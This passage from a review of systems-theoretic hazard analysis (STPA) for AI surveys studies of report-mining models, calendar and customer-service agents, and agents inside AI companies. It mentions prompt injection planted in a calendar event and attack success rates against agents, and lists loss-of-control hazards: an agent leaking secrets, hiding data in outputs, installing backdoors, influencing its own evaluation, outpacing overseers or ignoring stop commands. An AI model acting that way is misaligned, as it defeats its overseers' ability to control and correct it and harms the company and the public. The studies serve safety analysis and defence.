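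The general scenarios save work, but they end with "harm may occur" without naming a loss. Charnetzki and Pomales needed a particular use to judge how bad each scenario would be, so they chose a fictional intelligence analysis. They rated undetected poor output high in both technical risk and effect on the mission.

Schulker's group later looked at how far the first step depends on who does it. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, had a defending team and an attacking team analyse a drone swarm that guards a base. Both teams listed the same four losses: death or injury, loss of equipment, loss of the mission, and loss of sensitive information. The attackers put sensitive information first, while the defenders put life first. Their hazards largely matched too, but the defenders missed the possibility that a drone becomes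 uncontrollable. The agreement between the teams is encouraging, although this was a single exercise and guarding a base is a well-defined mission.

Other analysts have chosen equally narrow tasks. Davison, Walsh and Lau considered systems that gather intelligence from public sources in *Ensuring Safety in AI/LLM Systems for Open-Source Intelligence*. A student project, *Applying System Safety Engineering and Risk Management to LLM-based applications* (2025), analysed an app that finds errors in photographs of pupils' maths work.

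### Weekly reports at the Aerospace Corporation

The Aerospace Corporation advises US space programmes, and its managers write weekly reports on their customers. *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) analyses a system that searches these reports for "enterprise risks", or problems that affect several customers, such as a shortage of supplies at a launch base. An adapted version of XLNet, an open-source language model, labels paragraphs with a negative tone as risks. A second model compares risks across customers, and a person reviews those with a similarity score of at least 65%.

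Crombie and Byrne named four losses:

1. Customers' needs go unmet.
2. Customers' data are compromised.
3. The corporation fails to identify valid enterprise risks.
4. The system's costs take money from other priority technologies.

The third loss is failure to help, as in the painkiller-pump example, but it matters mainly because it leads to the first. The table lists their eight hazards and the constraint they set for each.

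| Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Managers do not record negative items | Guidance tells them to emphasise negatives |
| Malware in the open-source model | Security scan and monitoring |
| Flawed model logic misses a whole category of risks | Periodic review of the model's logic and design |
| Too many false positives | Tuning requirement on the false positive rate |
| System overlooks an important risk | Tuning requirement on the true positive rate |
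| Too many false negatives | Tuning requirement on the true negative rate |
| Excessive lifetime costs | Simple, cost-effective maintenance |
| Disclosure of confidential information | Protection against unauthorised access |

The first hazard is really a cause, but it is the best finding on the list. If managers leave bad news out of their reports, even a perfect model can't find it, and no test of the model would reveal the problem. The constraint has a drawback, because managers who emphasise negatives give the model more paragraphs to flag by mistake.

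The sixth constraint wrongly uses the true negative rate, which is the share of harmless paragraphs that the system leaves unflagged. A system that flagged nothing would score 100% while missing every risk. The constraint on overlooked risks uses the right measure, which makes the error less serious, but the two hazards largely duplicate each other.

Crombie and Byrne drew 13 control structures and reported 69 loss scenarios involving unsafe control actions, although their subtotals add up to 83. They found another 86 scenarios in which the command itself was not the problem, and proposed more than 100 mitigations. These totals partly reflect the procedure, since 39 scenarios came from writing three for each control structure. Most of the mitigation themes concern ordinary management, such as planning, staffing, design reviews and access controls. The AI-specific measures included choosing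 suitable training data and monitoring the model's inputs.

Their second case was a neural network that finds faint objects in infrared images of space. It was still a concept, so they concentrated on technical faults in the design. Monitors check the input images and the results, partly to catch images unlike those in the training data. The monitors also need training or tuning, and they found that developers would need tools to interpret the monitors' statistics.

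### An STPA of tools that do STPA

Engineers who use a language model for STPA depend on a tool that could contribute to an accident. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built such a tool and then used it to analyse AI-assisted safety tools as a class, which they call a "meta-STPA". Zafar and colleagues had already applied STPA to language-model tools in safety work, although Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues write that earlier research had analysed every system except the tool used for the analysis.

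The control structure has five controllers:

- the language model, which writes the losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints
- a layer of validators, which checks the result for errors
- a voting system, which compares the answers of several models
- an export gate, which blocks the PDF and email versions of an analysis that fails the checks
- the engineer on call, who can override the gate by giving a written reason

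The main analysis, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, lists 13 losses and 15 hazards. Both lists are longer than the handbook recommends for hazards. Tetteh and colleagues print nine of the hazards and leave the losses to reports released with their code. The nine include confidential content in an outgoing channel, untrusted input that the model treats as an instruction, a failed analysis that someone exports as if it had passed, and an invented safety standard. Most of these are recognisable states of the tool. None of the nine directly covers the most important danger, which is that engineers build a machine with a hazard the tool missed.

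Tetteh and colleagues used the analysis to derive eight rules for running the tool, such as logging every call to the model and recording the model's version. Another 21 rules cover how the model should write an analysis, such as making every constraint measurable. The researchers put the rules in the model's instructions and ran three main tests.

Tetteh and colleagues first tested whether models would arrive at the rules by analysing the tool. A keyword search found all eight operating rules and 18 of the 21 writing rules in the combined output of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4. It found three operating rules and 12 writing rules in the combined output of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They conclude that the rules are "derived, not asserted", but the models had all the rules in their instructions, and seven of the eight operating rules included an unsafe control action to report. The result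 therefore shows partly that stronger models follow instructions more fully. The same objection applies to a second tool, a code reviewer, for which the Claude models again produced all eight operating rules.

A run without any rules gives better evidence, because the two GPT models still produced an average of 4.7 of the eight operating rules over three repeats, compared with 3.0 when they had the full set. Some of these hazards are evidently easy to find from a description of the tool alone. An earlier run had suggested that more rules led to better coverage, but Tetteh and colleagues report that this did not replicate.

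In the second test, they gave the model 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a citation. The 21 writing rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, and the share of fully safe results from 10% to 80%. A general set of principles for Claude had almost no effect (1.05). Adding the eight operating rules made no significant difference either, as expected, since they govern logs and exports. The gain is large but concerns how the model writes, and no safety engineer independently checked whether the analyses found the right hazards.

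The third test measured completeness. The software creates a slot for each of the four types of unsafe control action for every command, so the model can't skip one. Claude Opus 4.8 filled all 156 slots and marked none as not applicable. Tetteh and colleagues count this as complete coverage, but the model may have filled slots that should have been marked not applicable. In the power interlock's table, four of the eight cells were either not hazardous or not applicable, and a command such as "flag validation errors" has no obvious duration to get wrong.

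### Checks around a closed box

In all three cases, the analysts treated each trained model as a single component, described it by faults that people can observe, and relied mainly on constraints outside it. The constraints from Schulker and from Crombie and Byrne also cover the training data and tuning, which shape the model itself. Tetteh and colleagues used models that other companies host, so they could change only the instructions and the checks.

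Dividing the planning tool into three parts helps engineers locate a fault, because they can see which passages the retrieval agent fetched. If the right passage is there and the answer contradicts it, the language model is at fault. Suppose the passage says that a bridge will open at 06:00 unless the river floods, and the answer leaves out the flood. Engineers could see the omission in the records, but not why the model dropped this condition after keeping similar ones in earlier answers. Developers could test more questions, but they couldn't work out from the model which other conditions it would drop.

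One of Crombie and Byrne's constraints requires the chief engineer's office to review the model's logic periodically, but no reviewer can read the logic of a trained network like XLNet. The office could instead keep a set of past risks from every category and check how many the model finds. This check would reveal a missed category only if someone had already included it in the set.

The validators in the STPA tool are similarly limited. They reject vague words such as "timely" and check cited standards against a list, but they would pass a constraint that a warning must appear within 200 milliseconds even if the driver needed it within 50. Voting could catch this error if another model gave a different figure, but not if both made the same mistake. Comparing the models' answers is also difficult. The tool, which matched words, found that models agreed on only 20% of hazards, whereas a comparison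 by meaning found 71%. The second figure is probably closer to the truth, but it comes from another neural network.

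## Language-model agents that call tools

The language models that answered planners' questions or searched managers' reports produced text for a person to check. An agent can also use software tools to change a calendar or send an email, often before anyone has checked its actions. The model decides whether to call a tool, reads the result, and decides what to do next. Many developers connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that makes it easy to combine tools nobody has tried together.

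In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) used STPA to find hazards in a language-model agent that calls tools. They then turned the resulting requirements into formal rules that a program can check.

### A leaked appointment

The example is an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. Its three tools list events, change an event and send an email. The user adds "STD treatment appointment" (for a sexually transmitted disease) at noon the next day, when they already have a work meeting with Bob. The agent suggests moving the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and reveals details of the appointment. The leak came from combining a tool that reads private events with one that sends messages. No tool malfunctioned and no attacker was involved.

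Doshi and colleagues do not draw a system boundary or a control structure. Their description implies a boundary around the model and its three tools, with the people outside it. They chose an agent with a single task on purpose, because they consider it difficult to state precise safety requirements for one with a wide scope. For each stakeholder they named a value and inverted it into a loss:

| Stakeholder | Value | Loss | Hazard |
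|---|---|---|---|
| User | Privacy | Private information leaks | Email includes private information |
| Other people at the event | Timely communication | Updates arrive late | None given |

The hazard is a recognisable state of the system, but what counts as "private" depends on the recipient, since an email to the clinic may mention the appointment. A hazard for the second loss could be that someone has an out-of-date time for an event. Doshi and colleagues also warn that the agent could move an important meeting or delete an event, but they don't develop losses or rules for these dangers.

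### From the hazard to a formal rule

The privacy hazard leads to a rule in four steps:

1. Loss: private information leaks.
2. Hazard: an email includes private information.
3. Safety requirement: notification emails contain only an event's essential details (time, location, title and description). They leave out private information, such as personal reasons for the change, unless the user authorises it.
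4. Formal rule: an event's details are private to anyone not attending it. Information derived from private information is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private to its recipient.

The last step matters most because the formal rule mostly replaces a model's judgement with the list of attendees. A model would have to interpret "private" and "essential" in the requirement, and might fail to treat the title of a medical appointment as sensitive. Bob is attending the work meeting but not the appointment, so a program can determine what he may see without any medical information.

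The other requirement is for the agent to tell attendees promptly when an event changes. The formal rule is that one email to every attendee must directly follow each call that changes an event. Unlike the privacy rule, which restricts where data may go, this rule restricts the order of tool calls.

The two rules can conflict. The agent chose 3 p.m. because of the appointment, so the new time is derived from private information. Read literally, the notification rule requires the agent to tell Bob the new time, but the privacy rule forbids it. The user could resolve this by confirming that the agent may share the time. Doshi and colleagues allow such confirmations but do not discuss the conflict.

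They propose four ways to treat a data flow or a sequence of calls:

- Block it, as with private data going into an email.
- Require it, as with the email to each attendee after a change.
- Allow it without asking, as with the first such email to each person.
- Ask the user, as when an email might need to include private information.

Developers can choose how strict to be. The most cautious policy in the paper blocks all emails once the agent has listed the calendar's events, but the agent has to read the calendar to find a conflict, so it could hardly notify anyone. A looser policy hides unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, or allows only approved templates. Requiring a call is harder than blocking one, because a program that intercepts calls can't make the model issue a missing one. The program would have to send the email itself or block all other calls until the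 model sent it.

### Labels for tools and data

A program can apply these rules only if it knows what each tool does and which data are sensitive. Doshi and colleagues want MCP to require at least three labels:

| Label | What it records | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether a tool can read, write or execute | The email tool can write to people outside |
| Confidentiality | Whether information is sensitive | The appointment's title is private |
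| Trust | Whether a tool's output is verified | An invitation from a stranger is untrusted |

The program can then stop any data labelled private from reaching a tool labelled as writing externally. Data can also be labelled "unsure", and the program then prompts the user. The privacy rule requires more than a "private" label, because it also depends on who is attending the event. Developers could add this information, since the proposed scheme accepts additional labels.

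Neither calendar rule uses the trust label, which mainly helps against attacks. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers planted instructions in a calendar event's description. An agent that could also run code could then be made to steal private data for the attacker. The same post explains that labelling tools one at a time is not enough, because searching emails may be harmless until the user adds a tool that can send data elsewhere.

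The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already has four optional hints about a tool's behavior, including whether it only reads data and whether its changes are destructive. A dishonest provider can label a tool read-only and still have it delete files. The July 2026 specification, MCP's *Tools* (2026), therefore directs client software to treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Staff at GitHub and OpenAI drafted a proposal for trust and sensitivity labels, but MCP's index did not list it as accepted or final in late November 2026.

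### Opacity behind a checkpoint

Doshi and colleagues want a program separate from the agent to check every tool call before it runs. The program would block a forbidden call whether the model had misunderstood the user, followed an attacker's instructions or made a mistake, so the check would work even though the model's reasoning is opaque. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a similar checkpoint and describe its guarantee as covering "the execution boundary, not the model's reasoning". The guarantee holds only if every consequential call passes through the checkpoint and the information the checkpoint relies on is correct.

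Rules about data are still hard to enforce because the model is opaque. The order of calls is visible, but once the model has read the appointment, anything it writes might draw on that information, and nobody can inspect the model to check. The program must either treat the whole email as private, which blocks many harmless messages, or guess and risk a leak. Hiding the appointment from the model before it writes the email avoids this problem.

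### What Doshi and colleagues checked

The study described the tools, messages, labels and rules in Alloy, a logic-based language whose software searches for a sequence of steps that violates a stated condition. It did not run a language model with these rules. Without the rules, the software quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email address. With the rules and confirmation steps, it found none, and the modeled agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants.

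The search covered every sequence up to a fixed size, so it did not rule out a leak that needs a longer one. More importantly, the messages in an Alloy model come with labels, so the check shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but not that a program could correctly label a paragraph a language model has just written. The program that would enforce the rules, the compulsory labels and the trials with real tools were still proposals when the paper appeared in January 2026.

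Sankar and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence on enforcement. They wrote their rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and tested five models as customer-service agents for shops, airlines and telephone companies. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the checkpoint, in about 2% of the test conversations, and none with it. They completed 72.7% of tasks without the checkpoint and 70.9% with it when each refusal came with an explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

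Results were more mixed on a second set of tests, where attackers tried to misuse the agents. Direct attacks succeeded 57.9% of the time without the checkpoint and 5.9% with it. But the agents had permission only to read data, and their success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecoms, where those tasks rarely required changing anything, the success rate stayed at about 75%. In the other fields, attacks therefore failed partly because the agents could do very little. Sankar and colleagues also took their customer-service rules from the policies supplied with the tests, so their results don't measure how well STPA finds the hazards.

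### Harms the rules miss

A rule about tool calls can't prevent harm from the text of a reply. For example, a patient who reads that a dangerous drug is safe may take it even if the agent called no tool. In customer-service and travel tests, Sankar and colleagues found that attacks through the reply text succeeded 30.2% of the time with the checkpoint and 41.0% without it. In medicine, attacks that led an agent to manipulate a diagnosis or ignore an allergy also remained a problem.

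Emails do pass through a tool, but the two calendar rules cover only who receives them and whether they contain private data. An email that gives Bob the wrong time would satisfy both rules. Developers could require the agent to copy the time from the calendar into the email, but a rule against a misleading or insulting explanation would again depend on how someone interprets the text.

Rules about data flow also don't prevent harmful actions that leak no data. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), which proposes a way to prevent leaks from MCP tools, gives the example of a delete command. A separate rule could require the user's confirmation before any deletion. A rule that stops the agent from moving an important meeting is harder to write, because the calendar doesn't record which meetings are important.

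### A trail guide with 1,159 hazards

Two of the six researchers, Yining Hong and Christian Kästner, had earlier written *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (February 2025) with Christopher Timperley. Its example is an assistant inside ChatGPT that recommends hiking trails, based on a real one from the company AllTrails. It fetches trail information from the company's database. As far as the three researchers knew, the assistant's only safeguards were its developers' instructions and ChatGPT's built-in protections.

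The researchers deliberately extended the analysis beyond the usual system boundary to include people whom the assistant affects only indirectly. With help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, they listed 20 stakeholders, including hikers, developers, organisations that manage trails, and local businesses. From these they derived 145 losses, such as inaccurate information for hikers, higher costs for developers and a lack of community engagement for local businesses. They then derived 1,159 hazards from the losses and merged them into 50. Analysing all the losses took the language model a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

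Four of the 50 hazards appear in the paper:

- The system doesn't personalise recommendations well or adapt to users' preferences.
- It recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions.
- It has no central dashboard for monitoring performance and feedback.
- It gives users no way to withdraw consent or see their data.

The hazard about trails is the best of these, but it combines danger to nature with danger to hikers, and the two have different remedies. The dashboard hazard describes a missing solution, so inverting it produces a requirement to build a dashboard before anyone has asked what the developers need to know. The 50 hazards that remain after merging are still far more than the handbook recommends.

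The researchers then designed controllers for three of the hazards but not for the one about dangerous trails. One idea was to connect users' social media or fitness accounts to personalise recommendations. They considered this easy and potentially effective, but it would give the assistant more personal data and worsen the consent hazard.

The later steps produced a more useful result. When the researchers analysed how data scientists update the model or its instructions, they noticed that nobody was responsible for making sure an operator looked at the planned dashboard. They added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false alarms, and monthly meetings with the operator. They treated the language model as an unreliable component and put controls around it, so they did not need to explain its errors.

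*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* is a position paper and does not test whether the controllers prevent harm. It acknowledges that the analysis quickly became unmanageable. By contrast, the calendar study defines only two losses and states one hazard, but it produces rules that a program can check.

### Who writes the labels and rules

A company with hundreds of agents may not want to write labels and rules for each one. Doshi and colleagues say toolmakers should supply labels with their tools, so that developers don't have to start over each time. A company can trust the labels on its own tools, and for other tools it can use approved vendors or require certification. Developers don't need to resolve every doubtful case in advance, because the program can ask the user. Keeping each agent to a narrow task also limits the number of rules.

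This works well for labels that describe tools, because an email tool can send data outside any company that uses it. It works less well for data, because the maker of a calendar can't know which event titles a user would find embarrassing. The privacy rule avoids this problem by using the calendar's attendee lists to keep every event private from people who aren't attending. Few kinds of data come with such a list, and Doshi and colleagues leave efficient ways of writing and maintaining labels to future work.

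Other researchers confirm that the work is considerable. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* identifies writing labels and permissions as the main burden of its approach. Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules to cover 43 tools in three customer-service domains. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them, but the proofs can't detect mistakes in translating the original policy into rules.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) automates more of the translation. One language model process generates formal rules from an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents, and another critiques them. In a medical test, the resulting rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded rules. This saves labour once a policy exists, but the rules will not cover a hazard that the policy omits. Developers would still need STPA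 or a similar method to find it.

*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) criticizes the need to list hazards at design time and proposes checking each action against a policy and the system's current state. Checking the current state helps when conditions change, but someone still has to write the policy, and deciding what it should forbid requires some idea of the hazards.

Some tools are also too general to label usefully. A command line can read a file, delete it or send it elsewhere, depending on what the agent types. Sankar and colleagues block such tools because their checkpoint can't determine what a command will do. Blocking them is acceptable for a calendar agent, but not for agents doing research inside AI companies, because those agents need to run code.

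## AI agents inside companies and agencies, and loss of control

Some AI companies already let agents run experiments and change the company's own code. Two STPA studies concern such agents, and a third applies its framework to an agent in an intelligence agency. All three studies start from the fear that people will lose control of advanced AI, and then examine that fear in a specific system.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes two official definitions of loss of control, which differ in how severe the loss must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models covers risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report uses the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain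 it. If a company took a day to stop a misbehaving agent, the incident might meet the first definition but not the second.

The three studies are not independent. Sean Fillingham worked on two of them, and Simon Mylius, who wrote the other, gave advice on both.

### A framework for how people lose control

Barrett and colleagues reason that control has been lost whenever a system breaks its safety constraints, so STPA, which finds out why that happens, should also work for AI. Their framework describes a set of archetypes, which are simplified control structures that recur in many systems. For example, a person may direct an AI, use an AI's advice to direct something else, or answer to managers and regulators who are controllers themselves. For each archetype, a table lists the ways control can fail and the features of AI that contribute.

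They filled in the table for only one archetype, which has four elements:

- a human controller
- an actuator, through which the controller's commands take effect
- a controlled process that contains the AI
- a sensor, which returns information to the controller

The braking and insulin studies treated the model as a controller, but here the model is part of what people are trying to control. Barrett and colleagues considered only the system in operation. They left out development, the layers of management and regulation above the controller, interactions between several agents, and malicious people.

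Each row of the table traces a hazard back to a feature of AI. In one row, the hazard is "System safety constraint X not met". The unsafe control action is that overseers fail to shut the AI down, or let it run for too long. The cause is that the AI has goals its designers didn't intend and obeys commands only when they don't interfere with those goals. Engineers can read a row from hazard to feature to find causes in their own system, while policymakers can start from a feature to see what hazards it might lead to.

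The "X" is a blank for users to fill in. The framework helps with the third and fourth steps of STPA, so users must already have defined their own losses and hazards, and they can't use the table to check whether they have left one out. Barrett and colleagues call the table preliminary and did not compare it with frameworks based on other methods. They also leave open whether it would work for an AI far more capable than people, for which an effective control structure might be impossible. They argue that modelling such a system could still be worthwhile, because designers might learn from the model that they should not build the system.

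### An agent that reads suspects' chats

To demonstrate the framework, Barrett and colleagues imagined an intelligence agency with legal access to the group chats of people it suspects of planning terrorism. An AI agent reads the chats and alerts a human officer when it detects a bomb plot. Other staff check samples of the agent's work and can update it or take it out of service.

Barrett and colleagues describe these roles under the heading "System Boundaries" but never state what lies outside the system. The control structure is clearer, with the agent and the officer who receives its alerts in the controlled process and the staff who oversee them as the controllers. The suspects and the messaging company are presumably part of the environment.

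The analysis has one loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and one hazard, an "unidentified bombing threat". The loss describes an event rather than the resulting harm, although the results table improves on this with "severe injury and loss of life". The hazard is too broad because it includes plots by people whose chats the agency has never seen, which nobody inside the system could detect. A narrower hazard would be that the agency holds messages revealing a plot that no officer knows about.

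The table of results also replaces this hazard with entries such as "Constraint on flagging conversations not always met". This is circular, because a constraint is an inverted hazard. In another entry, the constraint was met "but in a way that increases risk". For example, overseers might order the agent to flag every message containing a certain word, and the false alarms could overwhelm the officers. The constraint itself would then be wrong, and checking whether the agent obeyed it would not reveal the danger.

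False alarms can also hurt the people they accuse. One row of the table mentions these people, but the list of losses omits both them and the privacy of the people whose chats the agent reads. Privacy appears only in a scenario where the agent gives it too much weight and withholds an alert, a possible cause of the bombing. Jatho and colleagues handled a similar problem better in their study of facial recognition by counting both wrongful and missed convictions as loss of justice.

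### One research agent and one stolen secret

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) examined a language-model agent that runs experiments inside an AI company. The agent can use the web and can read and write the company's code, some of which contains valuable secrets. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy. The scenario comes from Korbak and colleagues' sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe.

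Mylius defined the system as the whole company, with the internet outside its boundary. The analysis covers only deployment, not the testing before it. Mylius listed six losses: intellectual property, research productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and the company's capacity to operate. All six are losses to the company, although Mylius notes that a full analysis might add other stakeholders' losses, such as damage to national security. To demonstrate the method, Mylius analyzed only the loss of intellectual property and one of 18 hazards, that the agent "transmits sensitive data to external entities".

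The analysis found causes that no test of the model would reveal. Staff who detect a leak might delay shutting the agent down because of pressure to finish a project, and the security team might lack the authority to overrule research managers. Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss. The evidence is thin, because he compares the analysis with the safety case sketch, which was never meant to be exhaustive.

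Mylius also answers several objections to using STPA in AI companies:

- It takes too much time and money. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that had probably led to at least four major incidents.
- Companies lack the expertise. Someone who already works in system safety can learn the method in a few weeks.
- It is subjective. There is little data from which to calculate the probability of an unprecedented disaster, so expert judgement may be the best option.
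- Existing methods are good enough. Without a systematic method, it is hard to check whether anything is missing.

The answer about subjectivity is the weakest. It explains why analysts can't rely on statistics, but not what a company should do when two teams of experts identify different hazards.

Mylius recommends that AI companies publish their method for finding hazards, and that companies without a structured method try STPA in a narrow context first. One or two people would run this pilot, compare its results with those of the company's current methods and record the cost. This would provide the fair comparison that the study itself lacks.

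### A coding agent at a generic AI company

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a paper for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a different loss from the one Mylius had studied. Their paper concerns a coding agent inside a generic developer of advanced AI. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to a company's code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment processes in time to prevent serious harm to the organisation or society.

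The system boundary is the boundary of the company. The six losses are intellectual property, integrity regarding the company's ethical standards and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and human control over internal infrastructure or code. The paper concentrates on the first and last of these. Its eight hazards are within the handbook's recommended number:

| Hazard | Comment |
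|---|---|
| AI has more permissions than its task requires | Clear, though it describes one component |
| AI's output enters the company's systems without effective independent verification | "Effective" needs a definition |
| Only automated components filter critical monitoring data before a person sees them | Describes the design of a safeguard |
| Safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy | Requires a way to measure capability |
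| AI receives a problem beyond what the company has validated it for | Not linked to loss of human control |
| AI acts faster than overseers can detect and intervene | Measurable from outside |
| AI influences the criteria, tools or data used to evaluate it | A cause of mismatched safeguards |
| Dependencies prevent safe rollback or shutdown | Almost the same as loss of control |

The hazard about speed is the most useful because overseers can measure it from outside the agent, just as they can measure a drone's distance from a tree. They can compare how long they take to intervene with how quickly the agent acts.

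Carlucci and colleagues analysed the company with three methods, each of which asks a different question.

STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) checks an early description of a system for missing or inconsistent controls. AI companies do not publish such a description, so Carlucci and colleagues assembled one from the companies' safety frameworks and reports, and from the law. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents did not specify, for example, who assesses catastrophic risk or who reports incidents to the regulator, although a Californian law requires both. They identified someone who could approve wider use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who could restrict its use. Companies may have assigned these duties privately, so these gaps are evidence only about what outsiders can verify.

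STPA then identified 22 unsafe control actions for three controllers: the safety and security team, the software engineer and the agent. In the paper's main example, the safety team stops the agent only after it has produced something harmful. The team may have noticed the problem in time but had to wait for approval, or the warning may have reached the team late. Either delay could make a correct command useless, even if no part of the system had failed.

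**FRAM** (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) looks at how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. Carlucci and colleagues found four ways for control to weaken gradually or suddenly without anything breaking:

- Under pressure to be productive, staff relax several safeguards at once, each for a sensible reason.
- The company introduces a new model, but its safeguards are still set for the old one.
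- Code written by the agent accumulates until it becomes the standard for judging the agent's later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and then check the code against the explanation instead of judging it independently.

These four patterns are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had access only to published descriptions. They say confirming the patterns would require data from inside a company.

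The STPA study by Carlucci and colleagues has no hazard for an agent that does too little, and no loss equivalent to the research productivity that Mylius included. Two of its unsafe control actions therefore lack a suitable hazard. In one, an engineer stops an agent that is working normally. In the other, the agent fails to write code for a valid task. Carlucci and colleagues linked both to mismatched safeguards and to problems beyond the model's validated use, but neither hazard fits because the main harm is lost work.

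### Why society is missing from the losses

Carlucci and colleagues deliberately excluded society's losses. They consider society a separate, higher-level stakeholder, affected by what the company produces. They argue that including society's losses would blur the system boundary and make the analysis too unfocused to yield useful requirements.

The system boundary limits which hazards analysts can list, but not whose losses they can include. In Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook*, losses may involve parts of the environment that designers do not directly control. The deaths of people living near the chemical plant were one such loss.

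Suppose a coding agent leaves a weakness in software that the company later sells, and criminals use that weakness to empty customers' bank accounts. The company's list of losses would cover the thefts under reputation, revenue and legal standing, but only if someone traced them to the company.

Adding losses to society might not change the list of hazards much, since many of the same safeguards would protect both the company and the public, but it would change how seriously the company takes each hazard. A company might accept an hour's delay in stopping an agent if it were risking only its own code, but it would find that delay harder to justify to people outside the company who could be hurt.

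### Is loss of control a loss or a hazard?

Barrett and colleagues describe two views of loss of control. In the more common view, it is a hazardous state that may or may not lead to harm. The other view, which they attribute to Francesca Gomez, is that it is a harm in itself, because losing control of an AI is psychologically harmful whatever happens next.

STPA allows analysts to treat loss of control as either a loss or a hazard, and a company may well count being unable to stop its own agents as a loss. Listing it as a loss also encourages analysts to look for the conditions that come before it. Most of Carlucci and colleagues' hazards describe such conditions.

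Carlucci and colleagues list loss of control as a loss and define it as a state in which people can't reverse or halt an AI's changes in time. One of the hazards that lead to this loss is that dependencies prevent safe rollback or shutdown. A company in that state can no longer reliably reverse or halt the changes, so by the paper's definition it has already lost control. The hazard and the loss are therefore the same, and no worst-case environment is needed for one to lead to the other.

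Treating loss of control as a hazard would solve this. Analysts would also have to say what happens next and to whom, which would be hard to do without mentioning people outside the company.

Listing hazards as well as losses also fits the way control may be lost in practice. A 2026 essay that takes its title from Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*, describes loss of control as an unfolding process, often a breach followed by escalation, rather than a single decisive moment. A hazard is a state that can last for weeks, during which people may still be able to recover. If an analysis lists only the final loss, people have no reason to act before it happens.

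### Working around an unreadable agent

None of the three studies examines the model's internal workings. Barrett and colleagues treat the AI as part of the controlled process, so analysts don't have to describe how it makes decisions. Instead, they ask what the overseers might wrongly believe about its goals, its abilities or the effects of an update. In the chat example, nobody can predict how a term added to the agent's instructions will interact with what the model has learned, so adding one could change its behaviour in unrelated cases.

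This approach is practical because a company can write down what its overseers believe and test some of those beliefs. Beliefs about the AI's goals are harder to test. Barrett and colleagues suggest that techniques for examining the model directly belong mainly to the development stage, which they did not analyse.

They also defend STPA by comparing AI with people, whom the method has always covered. They argue that a chief executive can control an organisation of thousands that is collectively far more capable than any one person, but acknowledge that AI may differ in speed and in how widely it can deceive. Another difference is that employees can object to what their colleagues do. The 2026 essay points out that replacing researchers with AI leaves fewer people to act as whistleblowers. Copies of one model might also all have the same blind spot.

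Mylius leaves the inner workings of models to a separate field of research and assumes that the agent may be trying to cause harm. STPA normally places the worst case in the environment, such as wind blowing towards a town, but here it is inside the system. Engineers have records of how strong the wind can get, but the damage a hostile agent could do depends on its abilities, which are hard to establish because the agent is opaque. The analysis also assumes that a weaker model, used to check the agent, cannot scheme, although nobody can read that model's inner workings either.

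Carlucci and colleagues treat the agent as a single controller and give general explanations for its unsafe actions, such as a learned policy that puts finishing a task ahead of obeying a command to stop. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it doesn't explain where that tendency comes from or when it will appear. In FRAM, they had to drop the usual assumption that technology behaves consistently, because an agent's output can vary as much as a person's. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls, so it does not cover the hostile agent that Mylius had in mind.

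### Hazards worded as things the agent does

All four hazards printed in Mylius's paper begin with "LLM agent" and a verb. The agent transmits sensitive data, creates unauthorised communication channels, embeds sensitive data in harmless-looking outputs, or installs backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system. These look more like unsafe control actions than states of a company. Carlucci and colleagues mostly describe states, but their hazard about the AI influencing its own evaluation also looks more like an action.

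A verb of action is not a mistake in itself. The *STPA Handbook* gives "Nuclear power plant releases dangerous materials" as an example of a hazard. The power plant is the whole system, though, whereas Mylius's agent is one component of a company. With a boundary around the agent alone, the same wording would be more acceptable. The hazards could be reworded to fit the wider boundary:

| Hazard as published | The same danger as a state of the system |
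|---|---|
| Agent transmits sensitive data to external entities | Sensitive data are outside the company's control |
| Agent installs or creates backdoors | Company's systems contain an unauthorised way in |
| AI influences how the company evaluates it | Company relies on an evaluation that the AI has influenced |

The first rewording covers more causes. If an engineer copied secret code to a public website by mistake, the data would be outside the company's control even though the agent had transmitted nothing. Mylius deliberately limited the study to leaks by the agent, so omitting other leaks is not an error, but a company that wanted to protect its secrets would need the broader hazard.

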